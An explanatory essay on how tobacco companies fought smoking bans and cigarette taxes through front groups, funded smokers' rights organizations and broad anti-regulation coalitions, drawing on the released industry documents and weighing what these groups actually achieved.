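# How the tobacco industry countered tobacco-control advocates, and what the AI industry's lobbying has in common with it

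## Why did cigarette makers need others to speak for them, and how is it known?

Tobacco control means the laws and public programs that aim to reduce smoking, including cigarette taxes, limits on advertising, warnings on packs, and smoke-free laws, which ban smoking throughout an indoor place. From the 1960s on, cigarette makers resisted these measures, both by disputing that smoking causes disease and by political means. They lobbied legislators, paid for campaigns that did not carry their names, and recruited unions, restaurant owners, civil liberties groups and smokers to argue on their side. Historians can follow this political work unusually closely because American lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal papers. Other industries have since used the same techniques, including plastic bag makers, according to SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies*.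 Critics of newer industries, including AI, now compare those industries to tobacco.

### The companies and their opponents

*Buying Innocence by Association*, by the journalist Levin (1988), reports that Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and RJ Reynolds, the maker of Camel and Winston, together had nearly 71% of US cigarette sales in the late 1980s. British American Tobacco, based in London, sold mostly abroad and owned a smaller American maker, Brown & Williamson. These companies competed for smokers but cooperated in politics, in the United States chiefly through the Tobacco Institute, their joint lobbying and public relations body, which opened in 1958. By 1986 the institute had a budget of more than $29 million. It lobbied Congress and the state legislatures, and it sent paid experts, whom it called "truth squads", on media tours to play down the risks of secondhand smoke.

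Public relations firms did much of the planning. Hill & Knowlton began working for the industry in 1953, when the heads of the leading companies met its staff at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed on a long-term campaign. Burson-Marsteller later wrote strategy for Philip Morris.

The cigarette makers' opponents were health charities such as the American Cancer Society, a Washington lobby called the Coalition on Smoking OR Health, and non-smokers' rights groups such as Action on Smoking and Health, which John Banzhaf founded. The non-smokers' rights groups changed the debate by arguing that even if smokers were free to take a risk, waiters and colleagues had not agreed to share it. In 1973 Arizona passed the first state law restricting smoking in public places, and Minnesota followed in 1975.

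### What the measures would cost

The companies calculated how such laws would affect sales. In 1992 Philip Morris staff compared smokers under different workplace rules, in a memo that the State of Oklahoma's *Quotes from Internal Tobacco Industry Documents* reproduces. Smokers whose employers banned smoking consumed 11–15% less than average and quit at a rate 84% above average. Where employers only restricted smoking to certain areas, the effect on quitting was much smaller and consumption barely changed. A year later a company analyst estimated that smoking bans would cost manufacturers more than a billion dollars a year in profits, assuming smokers would light three to five fewer cigarettes a day.

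The Tobacco Institute had made a similar calculation from a 1984 survey. People who worked under restrictions, mostly mild ones, smoked about one and a quarter fewer cigarettes a day. Over some 15 million workers, this came to 350 million packs a year and $233 million in lost revenue (at a dollar a pack, apparently after subtracting the third or so that went to excise tax). The survey cannot prove that the restrictions caused the difference, since light smokers may have worked in stricter offices. But the companies used such figures to plan, and concluded from them that they could tolerate laws requiring separate smoking sections but not complete bans.

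Taxes were the more familiar danger because a higher price cuts sales directly. Lesch and McCambridge (2022), in *The alcohol industry, the tobacco industry, and excise taxes in the US*, found that both tobacco and alcohol companies treated excise taxes as a key threat to profits. Advertising limits threatened tobacco companies' access to future customers. But the companies could hardly complain that a ban would reduce smoking, since they maintained in public that advertisements did not increase it.

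### The credibility problem

The industry argued against smoking bans by saying that secondhand smoke did no harm, but its own strategists doubted that this argument could win a vote. In a 1978 presentation on the fight against a California ballot measure, the Tobacco Institute said it had needed to "shift the battleground from health to a field more distant and less volatile". It chose government intrusion into people's lives. In 1990, Burson-Marsteller similarly told Philip Morris that its opponents were strong as long as the fight was about health, and that a company that denied the health problem set itself against public opinion.

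So the industry talked about freedom, argued that smokers and non-smokers could settle matters through courtesy instead of a law, and warned that restaurants and bars would lose customers. It rarely mentioned its own losses. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analyzed 65 papers on the industry's campaigns over taxes and marketing and found that the companies emphasized harm to retailers, farmers and advertisers and played down the effect on themselves.

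The change of subject helped only so far, because a cigarette company had an evident interest in whatever it said about restaurants too. It also had a poor record as a forecaster. In 1994 a Philip Morris executive conceded that the economic warnings "simply had no credibility with the public", which was no surprise when "our dire predictions in the past rarely came true". Two years earlier Hill & Knowlton had advised Philip Morris to consider a new corporate name, and had repeated the advice under three separate headings: financial analysts, state and local governments, and the general public. (The parent company became Altria in 2003.)

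The companies' remedy was to have others speak for them. In a 1989 document on secondhand smoke, quoted by Ulucanlar and colleagues, Philip Morris planners wrote, "We will need to talk in a variety of voices". The company would speak sometimes as itself, sometimes as independent scientists or businessmen, and sometimes "as the smoker".

*Smoking or My Job?*, a study of US media coverage of employers who refuse to hire smokers, gives some idea of what the company stood to gain. In that study, 21.6% of news items mentioned the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) or other libertarian organizations, and 17.2% quoted them. The tobacco industry, which had initiated and funded the ACLU's push for laws protecting smokers, appeared in 7.9% and was quoted in 2.2%. Reporters might well have called the ACLU about a hiring dispute anyway, so the money does not account for the whole gap, but most readers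 saw the argument without learning who had funded it.

### Third parties, front groups, astroturf and preemption

A third party is a person or organization outside a company that argues for the company's position. It can be sincere. The ACLU existed long before Philip Morris gave its national office $75,000 a year for three years from 1988, and it had its own reasons for objecting when employers policed private habits. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* quotes a letter describing the grant. Industry allies made the same point in their defense. Ray Scannell, a tobacco workers' union official, told Levin that advertisements the Tobacco Institute had financed against excise taxes took the position labor had always taken, and asked, "So who's using who?" Matthew Myers of the Coalition on Smoking OR Health asked why, in that case, the companies stayed so far in the background.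 Scannell's reply answers the charge that the unions had sold their opinion, but it doesn't answer Myers's objection, because readers of the advertisements could not tell who had paid for them.

A front group is an organization that a company creates or controls while hiding or playing down its role. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more loosely, for groups that tobacco companies create "and/or" fund. That would include many independent groups as well as sham ones, so the narrower meaning is more useful.

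Astroturf, named after a brand of artificial grass, is a campaign that looks like spontaneous citizen action but is organized and paid for by an interested party. Tobacco Tactics' *Astroturfing* describes a clear case from Australia. In 2010 the Alliance of Australian Retailers, which claimed to represent corner-shop owners, began advertising against a plan to strip cigarette packs of their branding. Leaked papers showed that three tobacco companies had given it about 5.4 million Australian dollars and that a Philip Morris manager regularly had input into how it was run. Large supermarket chains disowned the campaign, and Australia went ahead with plain packs in 2012.

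Many front groups sought preemption, in which a higher government stops lower ones from passing stricter laws. Town councils could pass smoking bans faster than lobbyists could travel between them, so it was easier for the industry to get one weak state law that blocked stricter bans in every town. SourceWatch's *Legislated smoking bans* summarizes a plan Philip Morris considered for places without such a law, which was to sue a large city that had enacted a ban so that other towns would see the trouble it brought.

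### From the 1960s to the 2000s

Cigarette makers did not always need others to speak for them. In earlier decades, according to Levin, states and cities mostly left tobacco alone, and senior southern politicians defeated the few attacks on it in Congress. That protection weakened in the 1970s, as states began to restrict indoor smoking and the non-smokers' movement grew.

Most of the alliances date from the 1980s. The Tobacco Institute financed a joint committee with five labor unions from about 1984, and in 1986 tobacco companies joined alcohol, trucking and other businesses in a coalition against excise taxes. In 1989 Philip Morris launched its Accommodation Program, which promoted shared spaces instead of smoking bans, and in 1993 Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance for the company.

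Officials continued to treat the companies as a legitimate party to policy until the 1990s, when, according to *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens to Understand, Expose and Counter*, the release of their internal papers badly damaged their standing. In 1998 the companies settled with most US states, and the Tobacco Institute closed. A World Health Organization treaty, which member states adopted in 2003, obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major cigarette makers had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise". *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes both the treaty and the ruling as official recognition of the companies' conduct.

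Exposure had mixed effects on the use of allies. Ulucanlar and colleagues think the companies turned to third parties more as their own access to governments declined. But potential partners grew wary. *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* reports that "fear of association" with tobacco divided the business opposition when the European Union debated smoke-free policy in the late 2000s. Tobacco-related organizations sent in 35 submissions, compared with 81 from health organizations.

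### The documents

The archive began in 1994, when somebody leaked confidential Brown & Williamson papers to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who deposited them in the university library. The tobacco companies sued and the university won, according to *The move to open*. Far more papers came out through the lawsuits that US states were then bringing against the industry. In American civil cases each side can demand relevant papers from the other, and the 1998 settlements opened those papers to the public. *The Tobacco Industry Documents*, by MacKenzie, Collin and Lee, says that six companies had to release millions of pages, and that most of the companies also had to keep the papers on public websites until June 2010.

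Besides memos between executives, the collection includes strategic plans, invoices, copies of checks and the papers of outside law and public relations firms, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). The invoices and checks can show who paid whom. *UCSF adds 151k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco Documents Library* (Glantz, 2024) reports that UCSF's online library held 17,893,389 tobacco documents by November 2024. About 2.9 million of these came from Juul Labs, an e-cigarette company, so the part that covers the cigarette makers had grown little since 2016, when Ulucanlar and colleagues counted more than 14 million documents.

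Such a collection is too large to read in full, so researchers use snowball searching, in which each search supplies leads for the next. In *Hiding in the Shadows*, Velicer and Glantz (2015) studied how Philip Morris had fought a Massachusetts rule that would make companies disclose the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Their first search phrases returned 2,001, 11,963 and 3,073 documents. They collected the names of people and firms from these, searched again under those names, and looked at papers with neighboring serial numbers, which often come from the same file. The last step is to check the resulting account against outside sources such as newspapers and legislative records.

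### Limits of the record

The courts could open only the files of companies that had been sued. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* lists Imperial Tobacco, Japan Tobacco's international arm and Swedish Match among the companies whose files are missing, and most of the documents retrieved for it predate 2002. Companies could also withhold documents under legal privilege and had a history of destroying them, so *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* calls its account of the industry's activities conservative. Keyword searches may instead exaggerate them, because a search for "strategy" will find schemes but is less likely to find records of the meetings where they were dropped.

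A plan in the files does not prove that anyone carried it out. Philip Morris planned a campaign against ingredient disclosure in Vermont, with postcards on restaurant counters, an opinion piece for the Chamber of Commerce to submit, and warnings that the state might next demand the recipes for ice cream and pancake syrup. The bill died in committee, and the company apparently never carried out the full plan. In Massachusetts it did mobilize filling stations and convenience stores against a disclosure rule, while the tobacco companies stayed away from the public hearing. But the rule fell because the tobacco companies won in court, and it is unclear how much the coalition contributed.

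Claims of success need the same care, since lobbyists write them for their funders. The business coalition against excise taxes was six months old when it announced that it had caused Congress to drop the proposed increases. In a 1984 paper, the Tobacco Institute boasted of defeating more than 90% of over 1,000 smoking bills in a decade. But most bills in American legislatures fail anyway, and the Institute conceded in the same paper that restrictions were in force in 37 states. Internal papers are therefore strong evidence of what a company wanted and whom it paid, but establishing what it achieved requires votes, sales figures or the text of the laws that passed.

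Most of the people who study the archive want the industry to lose, and this shows in their choice of cases and their tone. Glantz, who received the first leak, was also a campaigner, and Ulucanlar and colleagues state that they rejected the assumption that corporate lobbying is honest and cooperative. Anyone can check their work by reading the same memos in full. This is worth doing because details can change as quotations are copied from one page to another. The Oklahoma collection attributes the 1994 remark about dire predictions to Tina Walls, a Philip Morris vice-president, while SourceWatch's *Philip Morris on the truth about the economics of smoking bans* attributes it to David Laufer, a director of marketing and sales.

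## Did the smokers' rights groups represent smokers?

Legislators could dismiss a complaint about a smoking ban as self-interest more easily when it came from a cigarette company than when it came from a voter who smoked. The companies therefore wanted to speak "as the smoker", in the words of the 1989 Philip Morris plan. They did so mostly through smokers' rights groups, organizations that claim to represent smokers against restrictions and usually depend on cigarette makers' money. Smith and Malone (2007) examined about 1,100 internal industry documents for *"We will speak as the smoker"*, a study in the European Journal of Public Health, and found that the companies had created or planned such groups in at least 26 countries.

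### Forest

Forest, short for the Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco, began in Britain in 1979. The idea came from Christopher Foxley-Norris, a retired air force officer who smoked a pipe and cigars and disliked government interference in people's lives. In 1978 he approached the major British tobacco companies about an association of tobacco consumers. He was also looking for a salary to supplement his pension.

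Four tobacco companies (Philip Morris, British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco and Gallaher) came to supply almost all of Forest's money, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Forest*. In January 2000 Forest's director, Simon Clark, told a parliamentary committee that the industry provided 96% of its £250,000 budget, which left about £10,000 from everyone else. Forest's income also rose when regulation threatened the companies. It received £175,000 in 2010, when the British government said it would consider plain cigarette packs, £237,000 in 2011, and £346,000 in 2012, when the government consulted the public on the plan. Tobacco companies gave about £330,000 of the 2012 total.

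Forest spent its money getting people to contact politicians. Its campaign against plain packaging, Hands Off Our Packs, announced that 235,000 people had signed in opposition, though critics questioned whether all the signatures were legitimate. In 2013 the campaign opened a website that let visitors send a template letter to their member of parliament with one click.

Clark was open about where the money came from, and told a London inquiry in 2001 that he was "proud" to take it. Individual campaigns could be less open. In 2011 the television chef Antony Worrall Thompson launched a petition on the government's website for a review of the ban on smoking in pubs. Worrall Thompson was a patron of Forest and Clark had asked him to launch the petition, but the website showed only the chef's name.

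Even cigarette retailers were hard to recruit into smokers' rights groups. Smith and Malone report that one appeal asked 10,000 retailers to join, and four did.

### RJ Reynolds's field coordinators

In the United States, RJ Reynolds built a network of local groups, which it called the Partisan Movement. SourceWatch's *Smokers' rights* lists a 1987 company report titled *Building a Public Constituency* and a 1990 weekly activity report on the movement. A field coordinator's progress report, described in SourceWatch's *Smokers Rights Groups*, shows that the company recruited tobacco employees, retailers, growers and advertisers as well as smokers. Officials who read the resulting letters as the opinion of smokers would have been counting some people whose jobs depended on cigarettes.

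Fallin, Grana and Glantz (2014), in *‘To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts’*, explain how the local groups worked. The field coordinators recruited members, held meetings and supplied the agenda. They gave members petitions, letters to send to newspapers and elected officials, and a script for phoning officials, so members did not have to understand the bill or know how the legislature worked. In 1993 two former coordinators, James Ellis and Doug Goodyear, began running a firm called Ramhurst with the company's support, and by 1994 Ramhurst was supplying the field staff.

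The groups fought taxes as well as smoking bans. In a 1993 mailing, smokers' groups in Massachusetts invoked the Boston Tea Party to oppose proposals to raise the federal cigarette tax from 24 cents a pack to $1.24 or more.

### The National Smokers Alliance

By 1993 Philip Morris had concluded that ordinary lobbying was getting harder. According to a draft plan from that July, even members of Congress from tobacco-growing states were "losing heart". The plan was for what became the National Smokers Alliance, which Philip Morris and its public relations firm, Burson-Marsteller, created that year. The Alliance's president, Tom Humber, had handled the Philip Morris account at Burson-Marsteller and had earlier been director of government affairs at Brown & Williamson. Its vice president, Gary Auxier, had worked on the same account. The other directors in 1994–95 were a former lobbyist, a former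 co-chair of the Republican National Committee, a former Treasury official and a television executive.

*National Smokers Alliance* (Stauber, 1994), a hostile but detailed account, describes how the Alliance began recruiting by hiring hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to sign up smokers in bars and bowling alleys in Chicago, Atlanta, New York and other cities. In Chicago, according to the head of the membership drive, 180 recruiters enlisted more than 40,000 members in two months. That is about 220 each, or four a day, which was probably achievable in bars full of smokers. It shows that smokers were willing to sign a card, but not much more.

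Other members joined through full-page newspaper advertisements with a toll-free number. Everyone who called received three free months of the newsletter, *The NSA Voice*, ten cards for recruiting others, and stickers to leave in shops and restaurants. Each sticker had a space where smokers could write how much they had spent there. A member who signed up ten people at $10 each could win a T-shirt.

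The Alliance then gave its members another toll-free number they could call to find out which politicians or officials to pressure that week. In one mailing, it asked hundreds of thousands of smokers to write to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which was proposing to regulate smoking at work.

In California the Alliance reached smokers through bar owners. The Los Angeles Times' *Behind Fuming Bar Owners Is Savvy, Well-Heeled Group* describes its early 1998 campaign against the state's new ban on smoking in bars. The Alliance gave tavern owners coasters that read "I'm a constituent, not a criminal" and had spaces for a customer's name and address. The completed coasters went to lawmakers. Philip Morris ran a parallel effort under its own name, sending its customers their legislators' names and addresses, preprinted postcards and postage-paid envelopes. In both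 cases the organizers supplied the argument but needed smokers for their addresses in the right districts, which no company could provide itself.

RJ Reynolds was already running its network in 1990 when Brennan Dawson, a spokesperson for the Tobacco Institute, suggested that paying for smokers' groups to lobby Congress would defeat the purpose, because people would see them as "an arm of the tobacco industry". According to Stauber, the Alliance dealt with this problem by keeping the names of its corporate funders off its materials.

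### How many members were there?

The Alliance claimed more than 300,000 members by mid-1994. In a December 1998 press release, which Hotel Online carried, it claimed more than 3 million. The United States had about 50 million smokers, so 3 million members would have equaled roughly one smoker in seventeen.

Its accounts suggest something much smaller. Tax filings that the Los Angeles Times examined show receipts of $42 million between 1993 and 1996. Of this, more than $4.4 million went to Burson-Marsteller, and Humber's salary in 1996 alone was $450,000. Tobias (2000), in *Those Lovable Tobacco Execs*, quotes the anti-smoking campaigner Joe Cherner, who found only $74,000 in dues in the Alliance's tax returns. At $10 a year, Cherner worked out, this was enough for at most 7,400 members. (He also wrote that the whole $42 million came from Philip Morris, but Auxier named Brown & Williamson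 and Lorillard as contributors too.)

The 7,400 figure includes only people who paid, while the Alliance plainly counted many who did not. A smoker who signed a card in a bar or called for the free newsletter may well have agreed with the Alliance. But if all 300,000 members counted in 1994 had paid their dues once, it would have collected $3 million. Dues actually made up less than 0.2% of its receipts, so it could have lost every paying member with little effect on its budget.

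One of the Alliance's better-known recruits, the talk show host Morton Downey Jr., left the group. It had enlisted him in 1996 to help attract members. After doctors diagnosed him with lung cancer, he held a press conference and called the Alliance a front group for the tobacco industry.

### Did smokers agree with them?

A small group can still speak for a larger public, as most consumer organizations do, so the groups' low membership would matter less if smokers in general had wanted what the groups asked for. But Smith and Malone cite an Italian survey in which 72.2% of smokers wanted more regulation. Only 1.7% said they would join a smokers' group, but this is weaker evidence against the groups, because few people join groups of any kind and 1.7% of a country's smokers would make a large lobby. In the United States, Stauber wrote in 1994, half of smokers favored stricter government regulation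 of tobacco.

Smokers' support for regulation makes sense if many of them regret smoking or don't mind stepping outside. But they didn't necessarily like every measure. A smoker may favor separate sections in restaurants and still resent a higher tax, and a survey question about "regulation" doesn't distinguish between the two.

Forest EU, the Brussels office that Forest opened in 2017, has cited a poll in its own support. Tobacco Reporter's *Little faith in plain packs* quotes its claim that its positions are "representative of those held by smokers in Europe". The results of polls commissioned by advocates depend heavily on the wording. In a survey that Forest paid for in December 2023, the question listed four things that people can do at 18 (vote, drive, buy alcohol and hold a credit card) before asking whether they should also be allowed to buy tobacco, and 58% agreed that they should.

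The groups' defenders had two main replies to the charge that the groups were fake. One was that the people in them were real. "You can't make this stuff up," Auxier told the Los Angeles Times, adding that nobody was being forced. Dave Berryhill, a bar owner in Redondo Beach, said that he and others would have fought the California ban without the Alliance, though it made mobilizing easier. Another owner, Jim Keenan, called the Alliance "the only group on our side". Fallin and colleagues, who criticize the industry, accept that the American groups had grassroots members in several places.

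*Introducing oral tobacco for tobacco harm reduction*, a paper from outside the industry's own groups, also argues that smokers are almost absent from anti-tobacco organizations and from policymaking about their own addiction, unlike users of other drugs or people with diabetes. Smokers had no organized lobby apart from the pro-tobacco one, so a smoker who thought cigarette taxes unfair but distrusted Philip Morris had few places to complain. The paper suggests that smokers' ambivalence helps explain this, since people who half wish to quit are unlikely to organize around smoking.

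The other reply was that funding the groups did not give the companies control over them. Forest's website used to name its corporate supporters and state that the views on it were "those of Forest alone". Auxier complained that the companies should give the Alliance more, because it was representing their customers.

This defense is weak in the Alliance's case. Philip Morris conceived the idea and supplied almost all the money, and the people in charge came from the company's public relations firm. SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion* reproduces a March 1994 task list from the tobacco archive that suggests how the Alliance's planners saw its members. The proposed tasks included forming a political action committee, defeating some member of Congress, creating a litigation fund to which smokers would contribute so as to "get them involved", and paying for "a survey with favorable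 results that could be released". Even if nobody acted on the list, an organization that took its direction from smokers could not have known that the results would be favorable before asking them.

Some groups followed company instructions closely. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Tobacco industry front groups in Canada* describes a press conference at which a Canadian smokers' group was to present a scientific study as one it had commissioned. A lawyer and a scientist from RJ Reynolds were directing the public relations firm that planned the event. The association, which campaigns against the industry, found no sign that the group departed from the company's plan.

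Forest is harder to judge, because it has had a public face and a consistent outlook for decades, and its director may believe what he writes. Its stated aims in 2026 include resisting further restrictions on buying and using tobacco, opposing the "denormalisation" of smokers, and drawing attention to intrusive government. The best evidence against its independence is that none of its aims concerns what manufacturers charge for cigarettes or put in them, which a consumers' organization would normally take up. Smokers and cigarette makers both gain from low taxes, but they have opposite interests in the manufacturer's profit on each pack.

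### What the groups achieved

In some Nordic countries, smokers' groups gained a recognized place in policymaking. Smith and Malone found that officials consulted them, so a tobacco company that was losing its own access to officials could still have smokers present its arguments. Being consulted does not mean that the groups changed any laws.

The American groups did worst in local politics, where they should have been strongest. Fallin and colleagues judge them "ineffectual", particularly at stopping local smoke-free laws. Givel (2007) gives the National Smokers Alliance slightly more credit in *Consent and counter-mobilization*. The Alliance combined ordinary lobbying with public relations designed to mold opinion, and its efforts to weaken regulations and taxes were effective "only for some campaigns".

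California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces from January 1995 but exempted bars until January 1997. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Group Campaigns to Head Off Bar Smoking Ban* reported in 1996 that the Alliance planned to mail posters and petitions to more than 5,000 bars and taverns. The exemption then lasted a year longer than planned. The Alliance may have helped win the extension, though bar owners had their own reasons to ask for it.

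When the ban took effect in January 1998, some 200 bar owners met on the covered patio of a Sacramento tavern, filled it with smoke and complained of lost business in front of reporters. The Alliance had supplied some of their placards and petitions. That same week the State Assembly voted to lift the ban until at least 2001. The industry's side also got more newspaper coverage than the health groups did. But a similar bill had stalled in the State Senate the year before, and the ban stayed in force. Dian Kiser, whose organization had a state contract to help implement the ban, estimated after four weeks that as many as 90% of bars in restaurants and perhaps 70% of stand-alone bars were complying. She had an interest in a high figure, but the protests did not amount to a general revolt.

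The industry did better in Washington. Congress never passed President Clinton's health care plan, which included a cigarette tax of 75 cents a pack, and OSHA never adopted its workplace smoking rule. Smokers' groups had campaigned against both, but so had many other organizations, including Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group that took tobacco money, and Get Government Off Our Back, a coalition that RJ Reynolds hired a firm to run. No one can say, therefore, how much the smokers' groups contributed. In town councils, where they had fewer powerful allies, the smokers' groups usually lost.

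The companies seem to have drawn the same conclusion. A former RJ Reynolds field coordinator recalled that by about the third year the emphasis had moved to building coalitions, especially with anti-tax groups, because with them "you didn't have to defend your position on tobacco". By July 1999 Philip Morris had withdrawn its support from the Alliance, and Humber was writing to Lorillard to ask for money. According to Givel, the Alliance's national operations ended that year.

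### Forest and the vapers' groups today

Forest is still active. Until February 2024 its website named British American Tobacco, Imperial Tobacco and Gallaher as funders, but since then it has said only that most of its money comes from tobacco companies in Britain. In 2025 and 2026 Forest campaigned against the Tobacco and Vapes Bill, which would ban shops from ever selling tobacco to people born after a set date. It commissioned two more surveys in 2025, and in February 2026 it wrote to members of the House of Lords proposing a minimum age of 21 instead. The bill became law in 2026.

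Many newer groups speak for people who vape, and some of these also receive tobacco money, directly or through other groups. Tobacco Tactics' *Lobby Groups* reports that the Consumer Choice Center, set up in 2017 by the American organization Students for Liberty, has received funding from all four of the largest international tobacco companies. The center set up and funded the World Vapers' Alliance. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found no links between either the center or Forest EU and the consumers they claimed to represent, according to its critique *Big Tobacco and right-wing US billionaires funding anti-regulation hardliners* (2017).

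Vapers' groups have a health argument that smokers' groups lacked. Cigarette makers tried to move the debate away from health, but vapers can say that e-cigarettes helped them stop smoking, and governments sometimes agree. Watts, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *New image, same tactics*, note that a British government program now gives smokers vaping starter kits. Their main concern is young people who have taken up vaping, and they regard the industry's promise of reduced harm as a way to recruit them. Vapers include both ex-smokers and these young people, so a lobby that speaks for "vapers" can use the ex-smokers' case to defend sales to the young.

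After the Australian government announced tighter limits on vaping, British American Tobacco launched Responsible Vaping Australia, which claimed to represent vape retailers and called for rules like those for alcohol and tobacco. Watts and colleagues found that the group's advertisements on Meta's platforms targeted people interested in nightclubs and bars, and did not disclose its link to British American Tobacco. The Australian Taxpayers' Alliance, which does not name its funders, ran a similar campaign in newspapers. It also operates Legalise Vaping Australia, a partner of the World Vapers' Alliance. Parliament passed the restrictions in June 2024, and since October 2024 only pharmacies may sell vapes.

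## How did the industry work through coalitions that did not mention tobacco?

Smokers' rights groups had to defend smoking, which limited who would join them. RJ Reynolds was looking for a wider cause as early as 1990, when Tim Hyde, its director of national field operations, proposed coalitions built around "freedom, choice and privacy". Fallin and colleagues found in the company's files that Hyde wanted a national "movement" that would shift public attitudes toward government and big business. Such coalitions could recruit people who had no opinion about cigarettes or disliked them.

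Ulucanlar and colleagues distinguish these recruits from restaurants and shops, which can claim to earn money from smokers. A taxpayers' association or a civil liberties group has no such stake, so the company must adopt the group's own agenda and link tobacco to it. Ulucanlar and colleagues call this a "grafted" common interest and identified more than 50 examples.

### Get Government Off Our Back

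In February 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug, and in April OSHA proposed its rule on workplace smoking. RJ Reynolds responded in June with a newspaper advertisement that showed a man in front of a pickup truck. He described himself as one of America's 45 million smokers, "not a moaner or a whiner", who wanted the government off his back. According to the text, the government would come for "liquor and fast food and buttermilk" after cigarettes.

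That October, the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, which was already organizing veterans' groups against the OSHA rule, proposed building a coalition around the slogan. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) uses about 200 documents to reconstruct what followed. RJ Reynolds paid for the coalition, which was called Get Government Off Our Back, and the public relations firm ran it. The coalition aimed to stop the two federal rules, along with other restrictions on selling and using tobacco.

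The coalition's first press release, issued in North Carolina, named 11 member organizations and described a "grass roots movement". Tobacco companies belonged to six of the 11, and two of those six had "tobacco growers" in their names, so a reporter could have guessed who the sponsor was. By early 1995 the coalition had a new, national list of 39 organizations that no longer included the tobacco growers. It did include the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Rifle Association, a legal defense fund for home-schooling families and an association of western forestry companies. At least 18 of the 39 had received tobacco industry support, and three more had split off from groups that had. Apollonio and Bero found no such link for the remaining 18, though they had limited information about contributions.

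RJ Reynolds, then the second-largest cigarette maker in the country, did not appear as a sponsor on either list. The coalition wrote in its literature that civic groups had been forming across the country in response to government waste. Organizers also said they wanted to protect small businesses, because large firms "often welcome new regulations" that ruin their smaller competitors.

The coalition declared March 1995 "Regulatory Revolt Month" and held rallies in 12 states. The rallies gave RJ Reynolds's lobbyists a reason to call on state legislators who might not have wanted to meet a cigarette company. When the company recruited Mario Diaz-Balart, a Florida state senator, to speak at a rally, the discussion included "no mention of tobacco". Several legislators signed the coalition's resolution, which called for smaller government and a halt to new regulations.

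In a private memo to RJ Reynolds in April 1995, the firm described the coalition's objective as mobilizing people against regulations and legislation that conflicted with the company's interests. By August, people from the member organizations were signing opinion pieces that RJ Reynolds had written. At a convention of Ross Perot's supporters in Dallas, a tobacco lobbyist "wearing his GGOOB hat" told an interviewer that the FDA's plans for tobacco were "a perfect example of excessive regulation". Some organizations asked to join without being invited. But by the beginning of 1996, RJ Reynolds's external relations papers hardly mentioned the coalition. The earliest published account of the coalition's tobacco connection that Apollonio and Bero found dates from 2002.

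### Did it change the law?

In February 1995 the US House of Representatives passed a moratorium on new federal regulations, in wording that Apollonio and Bero say matched the coalition's resolution almost exactly. They found no evidence of whether this was deliberate. The rallies took place a month after the vote, so they can't have influenced it. The resolution could have, since it dates from October 1994, but Republicans had announced their Contract With America, the program that included the moratorium, that September. Lobbyists from regulated industries wrote the contract's sections on regulation, so the House and the coalition may have taken their wording from the same lobbyists.

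The rallies had a better chance of affecting the Senate, which debated the moratorium in March. The Senate instead passed a weaker bill that gave Congress time to review new rules, and the moratorium never became law.

Apollonio and Bero nevertheless judge the coalition "an unqualified success" that helped to derail both tobacco rules, which seems too generous. The FDA announced its draft rule in August 1995, when the coalition was most active, and an industry lawsuit eventually stopped the agency when the Supreme Court decided the case in 2000. OSHA did not withdraw its proposal until December 2001, almost six years after RJ Reynolds lost interest in the coalition. OSHA had also received more than 115,000 comments, most of which the tobacco industry had solicited, so the coalition was only one of several sources of pressure. Apollonio and Bero concede that its influence is uncertain because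 they relied on documents and press reports and did not interview policymakers. They have much better evidence that the coalition gave RJ Reynolds's lobbyists access to legislators who apparently did not know whom they were talking to.

### Why disguise pays

Economists and political scientists say RJ Reynolds went to this trouble because politicians discount protests from groups with an obvious interest, since those groups will protest whatever the public thinks.

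Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that voters oppose a bill. Then a group that everyone knows belongs to a cigarette company protests against it. The group would have protested whatever voters thought, so the legislator's estimate should stay at 50%.

Now suppose the legislator believes that the group is independent, and that it would protest 80% of the time if voters objected and 20% of the time if they did not. Out of 100 such bills, voters would object to 50, and the group would protest against 40 of these. It would also protest against 10 of the 50 bills that voters did not mind. Of its 50 protests, therefore, 40 would reflect real opposition, and a protest should raise the legislator's estimate to 80%:

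(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If the group is a front, it would have protested against all 100 bills, so the correct estimate is still 50%. The legislator overestimates by 30 points only because they are wrong about who is protesting.

Long lists of members make the mistake worse. If two independent groups of this kind both protested, an estimate of 94% would be justified. A legislator who saw 39 organizations on a letterhead might reasonably feel certain, unless one public relations firm had recruited them all. The list would then be much weaker evidence than 39 separate opinions.

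Disguise also harms honest groups. If the legislator suspects that any unfamiliar group has a 50% chance of being a front, even a genuine group's protest raises the legislator's estimate only to 60%.

The example assumes the legislator wants to know what voters think. Some legislators already opposed regulation and wanted a respectable argument for their position, so they had little reason to ask who was paying for the airplane.

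### Citizens for a Sound Economy

One of the 39 members, Citizens for a Sound Economy, did a lot of tobacco work under its own name. David Koch, of the conglomerate Koch Industries, and the economist Richard Fink founded this free-market group in 1984. Fallin and colleagues found that tobacco companies, mainly Philip Morris, gave it at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002. In the early 1990s, Philip Morris paid $250,000 a year to help the group start six state chapters. Oil, chemical, pharmaceutical and telecommunications companies also supported it.

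Some of the tobacco money was for specific campaigns. Philip Morris wanted to stop the cigarette tax in President Clinton's health plan, and decided to oppose the whole plan "behind the scenes". It gave the group $400,000 for a campaign aimed at undecided Democrats on one House committee. The plan failed, but the industry had already accepted a compromise tax of 45 cents a pack, according to documents from July to September 1994 cited in *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations*.

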